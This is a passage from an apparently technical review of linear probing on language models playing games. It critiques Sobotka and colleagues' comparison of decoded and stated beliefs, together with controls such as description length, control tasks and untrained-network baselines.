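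Mohan attributes this margin to the opponent's history of draws and discards, and concludes that the network implicitly models the opponent's hand. However, using some of that history takes only memory, not inference. If the opponent takes the 7 of hearts from the face-up pile, that card is certainly in the opponent's hand until it is discarded. The network's input marks these pick-ups, but the card-counting baseline, as Mohan describes it, gives the picked-up cards no more weight than cards nobody has seen.

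Remembering an average of about three pick-ups could explain the probe's whole margin in recall over Mohan's baseline. Suppose that 35 cards could be in the opponent's hand. A player who chooses 13 of them at random finds 13 × 13/35 ≈ 4.8 of the opponent's cards on average, the same as the baseline. If three of the cards are known pick-ups, a player who lists those and chooses ten of the other 32 at random finds 3 + 10 × 10/32 ≈ 6.1, the same as the probe. Mohan does not report how many pick-ups there were.

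After the opponent takes the 7 of hearts, a network that infers hidden cards would also raise the probability that the opponent holds the 6 or 8 of hearts or another 7, since these could complete a sequence or a set. Comparing the probe with a card counter that remembers pick-ups would show how much of this inference the network does. Without that comparison, the margin shows that the activations contain more than a list of unseen cards, but not that the network has inferred any card it did not see.

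Networks can also learn to play card games without encoding even this much linearly. *SkyNet* (2026) describes linear probes for the total value of an opponent's face-down cards in a different game. On the standard network, the probes did no better than always guessing the average. On a version also trained to predict hidden information, they reached an R² of only 0.168.

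## Linear probes on general-purpose language models at play

Othello-GPT and the rummy network each learned a single game from thousands or millions of records, whereas a general-purpose language model may encounter a game for the first time in its prompt. Sobotka and colleagues tested what three such models encode about hidden information in three games.

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, where B stands for billions of parameters. All three have open weights, so researchers can download them and record their activations, which the interfaces to closed models do not allow. Sobotka and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions, and ran the two larger ones at reduced numerical precision to save memory. Smaller models had trouble following the rules or the answer format.

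### The games and their latent variables

Two of the study's five main targets come from the repeated matrix games. In both, the prompt lists the payoffs for each combination of A and B and asks the model for its next action.

The first target is the opponent's strategy, the fixed probability that it plays A. Every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, and the history contained up to 30 rounds. A program, not the model, generated these rounds by drawing both sides' actions from random strategies, and the prompt presented one side's actions as the model's own. The prompt also warned that players may adapt their strategies, although this opponent never did. A model that acted on the warning would give recent rounds more weight than an ideal reasoner would if it knew the opponent's strategy was fixed.

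The second target is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. These games had no history and were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. The payoffs in the prompt fully determine the equilibrium, and Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a random variable from the players' point of view. Probing for it therefore tests whether the activations hold the result of a calculation rather than a belief about something unseen.

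The third target is an opponent's card in a larger version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game. Three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet from a stack of 100 chips over up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins. Language models play all three seats, so the bets are evidence of the cards only to the extent that the models bet differently with different cards.

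The last two targets come from The Chameleon, a party game played here with four players. All four see a category and 16 possible secret words, but only three learn which word is the secret one. The fourth is the chameleon. Each player says a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word. In one of the study's examples, the secret word is "industrial revolution" and the clues are "Factory", "Innovation", "Steam" and "Coal". The latent variables are the secret word and the chameleon's identity.

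### Two estimates from the same position

To decode the model's belief, Sobotka and colleagues asked it for its next move and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They split the other games in the same proportions as the repeated games, so they used 1,300 of the 2,000 poker hands for training, 300 for validation and 400 for testing. The Chameleon had 1,168 games, one for each of the 16 words in each of 73 categories, which left about 230 for testing.

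Besides the layer, the search covered the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the strength of a penalty on large weights, with up to 648 combinations per target. The best combination out of so many would score well on the validation games partly by luck, so the separate test set gives a fairer measure of its performance.

The search selected layer 10, the earliest available, for reading the opponent's strategy in both Llama and Qwen3. It selected layer 60 in Llama for distinguishing between two stated types of opponent. This order makes sense because the opponent's strategy is close to a simple count of past actions, while identifying the type requires comparing that count with two stated probabilities.

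To get the model's stated belief, they kept the rules and the history but replaced the request for a move with a question about the latent variable. In poker, they asked which card a given opponent was most likely to hold. They took the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" to "20" and rescaled them to sum to 1. For a strategy or an equilibrium, they asked the model to write out the probabilities. The model was not trained on these questions and had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

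The wording of one question puts the stated belief at a disadvantage. The models were asked for the opponent's "most likely policy", which is not the same as the best estimate of its strategy. If the opponent has played once and chose A, its single most likely strategy is to play A every time. That answers the question correctly, but its average error, measured by total variation distance, is 0.33, the same as for a random guess. The average of the posterior, which the probe's training favours, is a 2/3 chance of playing A, and its average error is 0.20. The models sometimes wrote their answers as fractions such as 4/6, which suggests that they were reporting the share of past rounds. The two answers get closer as the history gets longer.

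### What each player already knows

A player knows its own card and role, so chance levels depend on which player is making the estimate. Mohan's rummy study therefore compared the probe with a card counter instead of random guessing. As an equivalent baseline for each target here, the table gives the score a player could get by using its private information but inferring nothing from the other players' behaviour.

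| Target | Test games | Seat | Score without inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | 800 | The opponent's rival | Average error of 0.25, by always answering 50/50 |
| Nash equilibrium | 800 | Either player | None, since the payoffs determine the answer |
| Opponent's card | 400 | A player holding another card | 1/19, or 5.3% |
| Secret word | 230 | The chameleon | 1/16, or 6.3% |
| Chameleon's identity | 230 | A player who is not the chameleon | 1/3, or 33.3% |

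Sobotka and colleagues used two baselines. One guesses at random among all possible values, and the other always gives the most common value in the training games, or the average if the target is a probability distribution. In poker, knowing one's own card raises the chance level only from 5% to 5.3%.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference for the chameleon's identity. A random guess among four players is right 25% of the time, but an ordinary player can rule itself out and be right 33.3% of the time without using any clues. Over 230 games, that gap is more than two standard errors, so a probe could appear to beat the random baseline just by detecting which seat the model occupies.

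The seats in the table come from the prompts for stated beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues do not specify the seat for the trained identity probe. If its activations came equally from all four seats, a quarter would belong to the chameleon, who knows the answer, and private information alone would allow an accuracy of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%. The stated beliefs used the same evaluation data, which suggests that both estimates came from ordinary players. Even then, the right chance level is 33.3%, not 25%.

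The limits on attainable performance also differ. Even an ideal reasoner who knew that the opponent was fixed would estimate its strategy with an average error of roughly 0.09, because many histories are short. Nobody has calculated the best attainable accuracy for poker. If the betting revealed only that an opponent held one of the five highest cards, a perfect reasoner would name the exact card just 20% of the time. Low accuracy in poker may therefore reflect uninformative betting rather than a poor estimate.

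### Decoded beliefs against stated beliefs

The decoded beliefs beat both of the study's baselines on all five targets, and they beat the stated beliefs on all but the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues used a readout with no trained probe. On the Nash equilibrium, the stated beliefs did worse than always giving the average answer.

They compared the two estimates game by game, using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the strategy and the equilibrium, and McNemar's test for the card, the word and the identity. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences in error by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one method. McNemar's test counts only the games in which exactly one method was right. If the probe alone were right in 30 poker hands and the stated belief alone in 12, for example, the difference would be significant at the 1% level, however many hands both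 got wrong. These tests can show that a difference is unlikely to be luck, but they don't measure its size.

*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, an independent study of Llama 3.1 70B by Ilanyan and Jain, also found weak stated beliefs in poker. They collected 1,084 of the model's stated beliefs about hands in two-player poker and compared each with two reference distributions, one based only on the visible cards and one that also took the opponent's actions into account. The stated beliefs were closer to the cards-only distribution, so the model seems to have made too little use of the betting. The difference was small, though, at 0.014 on their measure of distance (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017).

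The decoded beliefs are more accurate than the stated probabilities, probably in part because the activations contain information that the models don't report. But the probe also has an advantage from its training. In poker, it is trained on 1,300 hands labelled with the true cards, so it can learn how these particular models bet with each card. The model being questioned is given only one unfinished hand. Training on labelled hands could make the decoded belief more accurate even if the activations and the stated probabilities contained the same information.

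For a fairer comparison, researchers could train a second linear classifier on the 20 stated probabilities, using the same hands and labels. If the probe on the activations still did better, the model would hold information that its answer leaves out. If the two did equally well, the stated probabilities would contain that information, but in a badly calibrated form.

The ban on reasoning also affects the result. Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions and found that these closed models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs on almost every target. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, performed about as well as the best open model or slightly better. The gap between decoded and stated beliefs therefore reflects what a model can say immediately and does not show how well it could do if it first worked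 through the evidence. They could not measure this gap in the closed models because the interfaces do not provide activations.

### Adding reasoning steps

Sobotka and colleagues next tested whether beliefs become less accurate when they take more steps to work out. The target is always which of two types the opponent belongs to, but the prompt describes the types in three ways, which the researchers call one, two and three hops.

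With one hop, the prompt gives the probability that each type plays A, and the model only has to compare these probabilities with the history. The earlier table of A's and B's shows how the posterior changes in this two-type game. With two hops, every round is labelled red or blue and each type has a different strategy for each colour, so the model has to look up the right probability for each round before making the comparison. With three hops, the prompt gives a payoff matrix for each type instead of its strategy, and the model has to derive each type's equilibrium strategy before comparing it with the history.

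The larger models' decoded beliefs identified the type with accuracy above 0.75 at one hop, but below 0.65 at two. At three hops, accuracy either stayed level or fell further, in some cases almost to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stated beliefs also became less accurate.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models can represent each piece of information in isolation but struggle to combine them. The probes recovered the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium separately, but results were poor on the three-hop task, which needs both. If they are right, a model could do well on simple tests of belief and then fail in a negotiation that requires several inferences in a row.

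### Robustness checks

Among the open models, the decline from one hop to two persisted when Sobotka and colleagues changed the prompt. When they renamed the actions Z and Y, or swapped the labels A and B, the accuracies of both decoded and stated beliefs stayed close to the originals. Moving the description of the two types from after the history to before it also made little difference. In poker, they replaced the card numbers with the letters A to T, multiplied the chips by 1,000 and reordered the parts of the prompt, and the estimates of the opponent's card remained stable.

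Sobotka and colleagues also presented the games as business problems. In the matrix games, the model became a chief executive choosing a strategy before each meeting with another firm. In The Chameleon, it became an analyst at an investment firm with a rival's spy among the four people on a shared channel, and the secret word became a passphrase. Decoded beliefs remained more accurate than stated ones, again except for the secret word, and accuracy still fell as the number of hops increased. But the smaller models lost a good deal of accuracy on the opponent's strategy and the secret word. They suggest that the extra story left these models less capacity for inference.

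A further set of tests used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Running them at full numerical precision changed the scores only slightly. The two smaller sizes were also available as base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The base models' decoded beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in most cases, and their accuracy also fell with the number of hops. The gap therefore does not mainly come from instruction training, which might have taught a model to report something other than its best estimate. Accuracy did not always increase with size. The largest model was the best on average, but whether the 8- or 14-billion-parameter model did better depended on the target.

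A possible objection is that the model is told to maximise its payoff in the original one- and two-hop prompts, but not what the payoffs are, so it has little reason to work out the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiment with payoffs in all three conditions. The type was still harder to decode at two hops than at one, and hardest at three, even though the larger models chose their best responses more often at three hops than at one.

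### Is composition the problem?

These checks do not account for the strength of the evidence. An ideal reasoner's accuracy depends on how differently the two types play, and the three conditions do not hold this difference constant. Sobotka and colleagues caution that the tasks differ in structure as well as in the number of steps.

The prompts printed in the study show how large the difference can be. The three-hop prompt requires a short calculation to find the strategies. In an equilibrium where both players mix their actions, the opponent plays A with a probability *q* that makes the model's two actions equally good. With the first type's payoffs, this means

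3.7*q* + 9.1(1 − *q*) = 8.5*q* + 4.2(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 4.9/9.7 ≈ 0.51. The second type's payoffs give *q* = 8.4/12 = 0.70. The two types are therefore much more alike than the ones in the one-hop prompt. The table gives the best attainable accuracy in each printed prompt, assuming that both types are equally likely at the start.

| Condition | Type 1 plays A | Type 2 plays A | Best accuracy after one round | Best accuracy after eight rounds |
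|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.28 | 0.63 | 67.5% | 85% |
| Two hops, blue round | 0.50 | 0.80 | 65% | 98%, with four rounds of each colour |
| Two hops, red round | 0.82 | 0.05 | 88.5% | (as above) |
| Three hops | 0.51 | 0.70 | 60% | 72% |

After eight rounds of this game, an accuracy of 0.65 would be fairly close to the limit at three hops but 20 points below it at one hop. Accuracy could therefore drop from one hop to three even if the model reasoned equally well in both conditions.

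Each prompt is only one draw, and the average limit on accuracy depends on how the researchers chose the payoffs. If they drew payoffs at random and kept every game, two thirds of the matrices would have an equilibrium in which the opponent always plays the same action. In about 22% of games, both types would always play the same action, so no history could distinguish them. In another 22%, the two types would always play opposite actions, so a single round would identify the opponent's type. The three-hop score is hard to interpret without the best attainable accuracy for the games actually used.

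The three-hop prompt also specifies that the opponent's type determines its strategy, but omits the necessary assumption that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. A model that expected a less calculating opponent would reach different conclusions from the same history. The equilibrium can be decoded separately, but this doesn't help much, because beating the baselines on that target doesn't require great precision. To distinguish 0.51 from 0.70, the model needs both estimates to be accurate to well within 0.1.

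The drop in the open models' accuracy from one hop to two is stronger evidence for a failure of composition. In the printed prompts, the two-hop evidence is much better than the one-hop evidence, so an ideal reasoner's accuracy would rise. This is also likely to hold on average. If each strategy is a random probability between 0 and 1, the two types would be within 0.1 of each other in 19% of one-hop games, but within 0.1 for both colours in only about 4% of two-hop games.

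The closed models support this interpretation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing, stated the opponent's type more accurately at two hops than at one. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to the effect calculated above, that a second pair of strategies makes it more likely that at least one pair separates the types. GPT-5.4 mini, which could not reason in writing, was less accurate at two hops, like the open models. The prompt contained the information needed for a better answer, and the models that could work through it step by step used it.

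The model's estimate can also change as it writes out its reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The opponent used one of five fixed strategies, which the prompt did not reveal. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the researchers read the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy after each sentence of its reasoning. The estimate settled on the right strategy, and the model's probability of defecting then rose sharply. This is only one example, but a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt, as in the central study, would miss any belief that forms during the reasoning.

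Evidence from outside games also suggests that models have difficulty combining two facts without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each stated that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scored 33.3%. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. These models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so the result does not carry over directly.

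The effect of the unrelated text suggests another possible cause of the two-hop decline. The two-hop prompt is longer than the one-hop prompt, with twice as many strategies and a colour for every round, so the open models may have had trouble finding the right numbers among so many rather than combining them. Adding irrelevant strategies and colours to the one-hop prompt would test this, since it would lengthen the prompt without adding a step.

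A similar change would give the three-hop condition a fair test. Researchers could give the model the same history with two different descriptions of the opponent. One would state that the first type plays A with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.70. The other would give the two payoff matrices and state that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. The best attainable accuracy would be the same for both, so a lower score with the matrices would have to come from having to derive the strategies.

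## Does the probe read an estimate or compute one?

A linear probe can often recover hidden information, such as an opponent's type, from a language model's activations, but its accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the inference the model did. The model may have inferred the type from the history of play and stored the result for the probe to read. Or the model may have stored only the history, and the probe may have learned from thousands of labelled games how to infer the type from it.

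Training doesn't favour either reading an estimate or computing one, because it only pushes the probe's output towards p(z | h), the probability of each value of the latent variable z given the activations h. If the activations preserve the history in a form that the probe can use, this is the Bayesian posterior given that history, whatever the model has inferred.

### How a weighted sum reproduces Bayes' rule

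In the earlier two-type example, every A multiplies the odds on type 2 by 2.25, and every B multiplies them by about 0.51. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so with an even prior

log-odds of type 2 = 0.81 × (number of A's) − 0.67 × (number of B's).

After A, B, A, the log-odds are 0.96 (using unrounded weights), which corresponds to a probability of 0.72. A linear probe computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can reproduce Bayes' rule from the counts of A and B alone. If the activations record each round separately, even the counts are unnecessary, because the probe can give every A a weight of 0.81 and every B a weight of −0.67. Llama's activations contain such records. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to recover individual past actions from the round 15 activations, and the probes were almost perfect for the first and last rounds.

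Suppose one model stores only the actions A, B, A, while another combines them and stores the log-odds of 0.96. Linear probes on the two models would both output 0.72 and score equally well on every test game.

Measuring the amount of information in the activations cannot show whether a probe reads an estimate or computes one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that activations cannot contain more information about a label than the text that produced them. They also argue that different texts practically never produce identical activations, which would mean that the activations as a whole contain exactly as much information as the text. They therefore consider it a false choice to ask whether a representation encodes the answer or the probe has learned it, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available.

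That advice suits a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations contain. But to find out how much inference the model has already done, the researcher needs a measure that reflects how much computation is left for the probe.

### Controls for probes

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed the comparisons researchers have used to interpret a probe's score. Some early studies compared it with the score from always guessing the most common label. Others trained the same probe on a network with random weights, or estimated an upper bound from human performance or a dedicated model. Control tasks and description length, both explained below, came later. The table lists these controls and three others, with the explanation each can rule out.

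| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Reported by Sobotka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess or most common value | The score reflects only how common each value is | Yes |
| Separate games for training and testing | The probe has memorized individual games | Yes, but unclear for description length |
| Linear predictor on raw observations | The answer is a weighted sum of facts in the prompt | Matrix games with Llama only |
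| Untrained network | Any large network would give the same score | No |
| Description length | The probe needs most of the data to learn the answer | Opponent's type, one hop only |
| Control task with random labels | The probe could have learned arbitrary labels equally well | No |
| Nonlinear probe | A low score is due only to the limits of a linear probe | Opponent's type |
| Ideal posterior as a ceiling | The probe has found a trace of the answer in the data | No |

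The random and most-common-value baselines are the weakest. A probe that adds up stored actions would beat both, because the actions are evidence about the opponent.

### Strategies that change from game to game

The weights 0.81 and −0.67 work only if the two types play the same way in every game. If type 1 plays A with probability p₁ and type 2 with probability p₂, the general formula, with n_A and n_B for the number of A's and B's, is

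log-odds of type 2 = n_A ln(p₂/p₁) + n_B ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)).

Swapping the two strategies reverses the signs, so each A now lowers the log-odds of type 2 by 0.81, and no fixed weight is right for both games. If both types' strategies are drawn from the same distribution, an A favours type 1 as often as type 2, and the best fixed weight for it is zero. Adding p₁ and p₂ as inputs doesn't help, because the strategies alone carry no information about the opponent's type. A linear predictor trained on all these numbers should therefore always give each type a probability of 0.5.

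The correct formula multiplies the counts by quantities that depend on the stated strategies. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot do this multiplication. If it can identify the type from the activations, the model must already have combined the history with the strategies nonlinearly.

Sobotka and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. They trained a linear predictor on the raw observations: the actions and payoffs of every past round, the payoff matrix, the round number and, when the target was the opponent's type, the candidate strategies or payoff matrices. They used the same training, validation and test games as for the probe. On the opponent's type, this predictor scored at chance, as the algebra implies, while the probe scored well above chance.

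The predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy. This target is close to the share of A's in the history, which a weighted sum can approximate but not reproduce exactly. Three A's and one B imply a 0.67 chance of A next, while eleven A's and nine B's imply only 0.55. Both histories contain two more A's than B's, so a predictor that gives each A and B a fixed weight cannot tell them apart. The probe's small advantage could be because the model has converted the counts into a share, but most of the probe's accuracy on this target requires only a record of the moves.

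The predictor also stayed at chance on the Nash equilibrium, which is surprising if the payoffs were random and no games were excluded. In half of such games, one of the opponent's actions is better for it whatever the other player does. A linear predictor can find that action by comparing the opponent's total payoff for each action, so it should beat chance. It should fail only in games with a mixed equilibrium, where the opponent randomises between its actions. Reversing the sign of every payoff leaves a mixed equilibrium unchanged but reverses the output of any weighted sum, so the best weights are again zero. This suggests that either all the games had mixed equilibria or the predictor was poorly trained.

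No one has run this control on poker or The Chameleon, or on the other two models. The control matters most for poker, because a weighted sum of the bets might predict an opponent's card fairly well if the models tend to bet more with higher cards. In the rummy study, a baseline of this kind, counting the visible cards, accounted for most of the probe's advantage over random guessing.

### Would an untrained network do as well?

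Beating the raw-observation predictor shows that the activations contain some nonlinear function of the prompt, but that function need not be a belief. To see why, take the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

If a network happened to compute (x + y)² and (x − y)², a linear probe could recover the product xy as a weighted sum of the two, even if the network didn't represent the product anywhere. A large network computes thousands of nonlinear functions of its input, and a probe with a weight for each can combine them into many quantities that the network never computed.

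One test is to train the probe on an untrained network. The network's random weights mix the input nonlinearly, but it has learned nothing about games, so whatever the probe extracts must come from this mixing and the probe's own training. Studies that Belinkov reviews found that probes can recover a good deal of information even from random features. Karvonen found the same with untrained chess networks.

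Sobotka and colleagues report no such comparison, though it would not require training another language model. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) randomised all the weights of a trained language model except those that turn words into vectors, then trained the same probes on the original and randomised versions. Doing this with Llama would show how much of the probes' accuracy on the opponent's type comes from what the model learned.

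The results by layer offer some indirect evidence that the probe reads an estimate. At one hop, where the prompt states each type's strategy, Sobotka and colleagues found almost no usable information about the opponent's type in the early layers of all three models, and much more in the later middle layers. If any nonlinear mixing were enough for the probe to compute the type, it might already do well on the early layers. But attention may not yet have brought the stated strategies to the last token in those layers, so a randomised model would still be a better test.

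### Description length

A probe should need only a small number of labelled games to learn an estimate that the model already stores. If one direction in the activations gives the log-odds of type 2, the probe has to learn only that direction and a scale. A probe that has to compute the estimate from thousands of generic features will usually need more games. With enough games, both probes may reach the same accuracy, so comparing only their final accuracy can miss this difference.

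Voita and Titov measure the difference with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender divides the labels into blocks and sends the first block using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. A label to which the probe gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so with two types, a label predicted at 0.5 takes one bit and a label predicted at 0.72 takes 0.47. If the probe learns slowly, the early blocks take more bits.

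Description length can reveal a difference between two probing tasks even when their accuracies suggest the opposite. In one of Voita and Titov's tests, probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, an older language model, predicted either each word's part of speech or a random tag assigned to that word. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags.

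Sobotka and colleagues applied the online method to the opponent's type at one hop. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the activations divided by the number needed with the probe's help. Compression peaked at 1.85 for Llama (layer 40), 1.82 for Qwen3 (layer 50) and 1.20 for gpt-oss (layer 20). With two equally likely types, a compression of 1.85 means 0.54 bits per label, and 1.20 means 0.83.

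Compression well above 1 is not enough to support their inference that the probes recover information from the activations instead of fitting the answer themselves. A probe that adds up stored actions would also compress the labels if the two strategies never changed. Untrained networks achieve compression above 1 too. When Voita and Titov's probes judged whether two phrases referred to the same thing, a task with two possible labels, compression was 4.0 on the trained model's first layer and 3.1 on the randomised version. Those figures are not comparable with the ones for games, but they show why 1 is the wrong reference point.

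The figures for the larger models are also suspiciously high. If each type's probability of playing A is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, even an ideal reasoner would be left with roughly 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the type, averaged over histories of 1 to 15 rounds. This limits compression to about 1.8, or about 1.7 for histories of 0 to 14 rounds. A real probe should do worse because it has to learn from the early blocks, yet Llama and Qwen3 reached 1.85 and 1.82.

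The types may have been easier to distinguish than this calculation assumes, since Sobotka and colleagues do not say how they chose them. Another possibility is leakage between blocks. They used all 15 rounds of 500 games but do not say whether they kept all rounds of a game in the same block. The prompt states both strategies, and a pair such as 0.28 and 0.63 nearly identifies the game. A probe trained on round 3 could therefore match round 12 to the same game and reproduce its label without using the history. Keeping each game within one block would rule this out. The main accuracy results do not have this problem, because they come from independently played games.

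### Control tasks

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, applied to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

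| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe could have achieved nearly the same accuracy by memorizing. Even the linear probe learned many of the random tags, so using a linear probe reduces memorization but doesn't prevent it.

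Belinkov notes that control tasks are hard to extend beyond properties of single words. Each random label must be attached to something that appears in both the training and test data, as words do. If the opponents' types were shuffled among unrelated games, nothing the probe memorized would help on new games, so its control score would be close to chance however flexible it was. For the two-type game, researchers could instead assign a random type to each of the 256 possible histories of eight rounds.

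A probe that computes the posterior from stored actions would easily pass this test. Its eight action weights could reproduce Bayes' rule but not fit 256 random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks can therefore show that a probe isn't memorizing without showing that the model has done the inference.

Low selectivity can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that random labels isolate what the probe does, since the language model's representations may help the probe learn them.

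Probes can also succeed by using a feature that merely correlates with the target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed this with artificial text and a representation that did not contain the concept being probed. Accuracy was at chance, about 50%, when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, and rose as the correlation increased. In poker, pot size probably correlates with the opponent's card, so a probe could beat chance by detecting a large pot.

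A more recent variant of the control task could test for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for position, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

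A poker study could likewise shuffle the opponents' cards among hands with the same pot. This would lower the score of a probe that also uses the order of the bets, but not of one that detects only the pot. The shuffled hands must differ in some of the evidence, because hands with the same player's card and the same bets all have the same posterior, and shuffling the opponents' cards among them would not lower even a perfect probe's expected score.

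Control tasks remain in use despite these limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a high score reflects the probe's capacity.

### Nonlinear probes and the decline with hops

A nonlinear probe is more useful for explaining why a linear probe scores low than why it scores high. Linear probes identified the opponent's type less accurately as the number of reasoning steps increased. The models may have failed to combine the steps, or combined them but stored the result in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

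Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Its accuracy declined in the same way, again most sharply from one hop to two. If the models had stored the two-hop result nonlinearly, this more flexible probe should have recovered at least some of what the linear one missed. High accuracy would have been ambiguous, because such a probe can do some of the inference itself. The decline is stronger evidence that the models did not have the answer in an accessible form.

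That evidence is limited because a flexible probe needs enough examples to find a complicated pattern. A few thousand games may be too few when each activation vector contains thousands of numbers. The comparison supports only the conclusion Sobotka and colleagues draw, that the linear restriction does not fully explain the decline. Training the nonlinear probe on increasing numbers of two-hop games would show whether its accuracy had stopped improving.

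### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

All these comparisons depend on how researchers score the probe. The dealer's record lists one card per hand, while the posterior gives a probability for every card. Suppose the betting shows only that the opponent holds one of the five highest cards, each equally likely. An ideal reasoner gives each a probability of 0.2. An overconfident estimate gives the 20 a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 19 cards. Guessing the most likely card, with ties broken arbitrarily, is right in 20% of such hands under either estimate, so the two have the same accuracy.

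Log loss, the cross-entropy used in training, distinguishes the ideal reasoner from the overconfident estimate. The ideal reasoner's average loss is 1.61. The overconfident estimate's is 6.04 because it gives almost no probability to the true card in four hands out of five.

Pimentel and colleagues use a standard decomposition that explains why this works even though each hand reveals only one card. If p is the true posterior and q is the probe's output, then

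average log loss = H(z | h) + average KL(p ‖ q).

The first term is the uncertainty about z that remains given the activations, which no probe can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they match. In the two-type game after A, B, A, predicting type 2 with probability 0.90 instead of 0.72 raises the average loss by 0.13, which is the divergence between the two distributions. The accuracy is the same because both predictions favour type 2.

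The same equation holds with the visible history in place of the activations. The first term is then the same for any two estimates based on that history, so the one with the lower log loss is closer to the posterior on average. Researchers can make this comparison even in poker, where they have no formula for the posterior. They need many hands, because a single card is a noisy label for a distribution. For example, an accuracy of 10% on 400 hands has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

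In the two-type game, researchers can avoid most of this noise by comparing the probe's output with the posterior game by game. They can also compare the probe's accuracy with the best attainable accuracy. Sobotka and colleagues do not report the best attainable accuracy, and they report a score based on log loss only for the opponent's type, in the description-length test.

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions come true. Among the games where it gives type 2 a probability of about 0.7, the opponent should be type 2 about 70% of the time. Log loss is needed alongside calibration, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 for two equally common types is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell them apart.

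A well-calibrated decoded belief also doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model overreacts to evidence and stores log-odds twice as large as they should be. After A, B, A, it stores 1.91, a probability of 0.87. A probe trained on the true types would learn to halve the log-odds and output a probability of 0.72. Training on the true types corrects any error that changing the probe's weights can correct, so the decoded belief can be more accurate than any estimate the model has formed.

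## Readouts that need no labelled games

A readout that uses no labelled games cannot learn from labels to infer the hidden information itself, as a trained probe can. It also works when the hidden information is never revealed, as in a real negotiation where the other side keeps its lowest acceptable offer secret. Some of these readouts use the model's own vocabulary to translate activations into words. Others pass the activations to a second language model and prompt it to describe what they contain.

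### Projecting activations onto words

A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's output vector and the final activation vector. The logit lens applies this step to activations from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers.

In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts for The Chameleon, the category is US presidents and the first two clues are "Chicago" and "Democrat". Suppose the activation vector at this point is (2, 1, 0.5). These numbers are invented, and real vectors contain thousands of numbers.

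| Candidate | Output vector | Score | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| obama | (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) | 2.9 | 0.54 |
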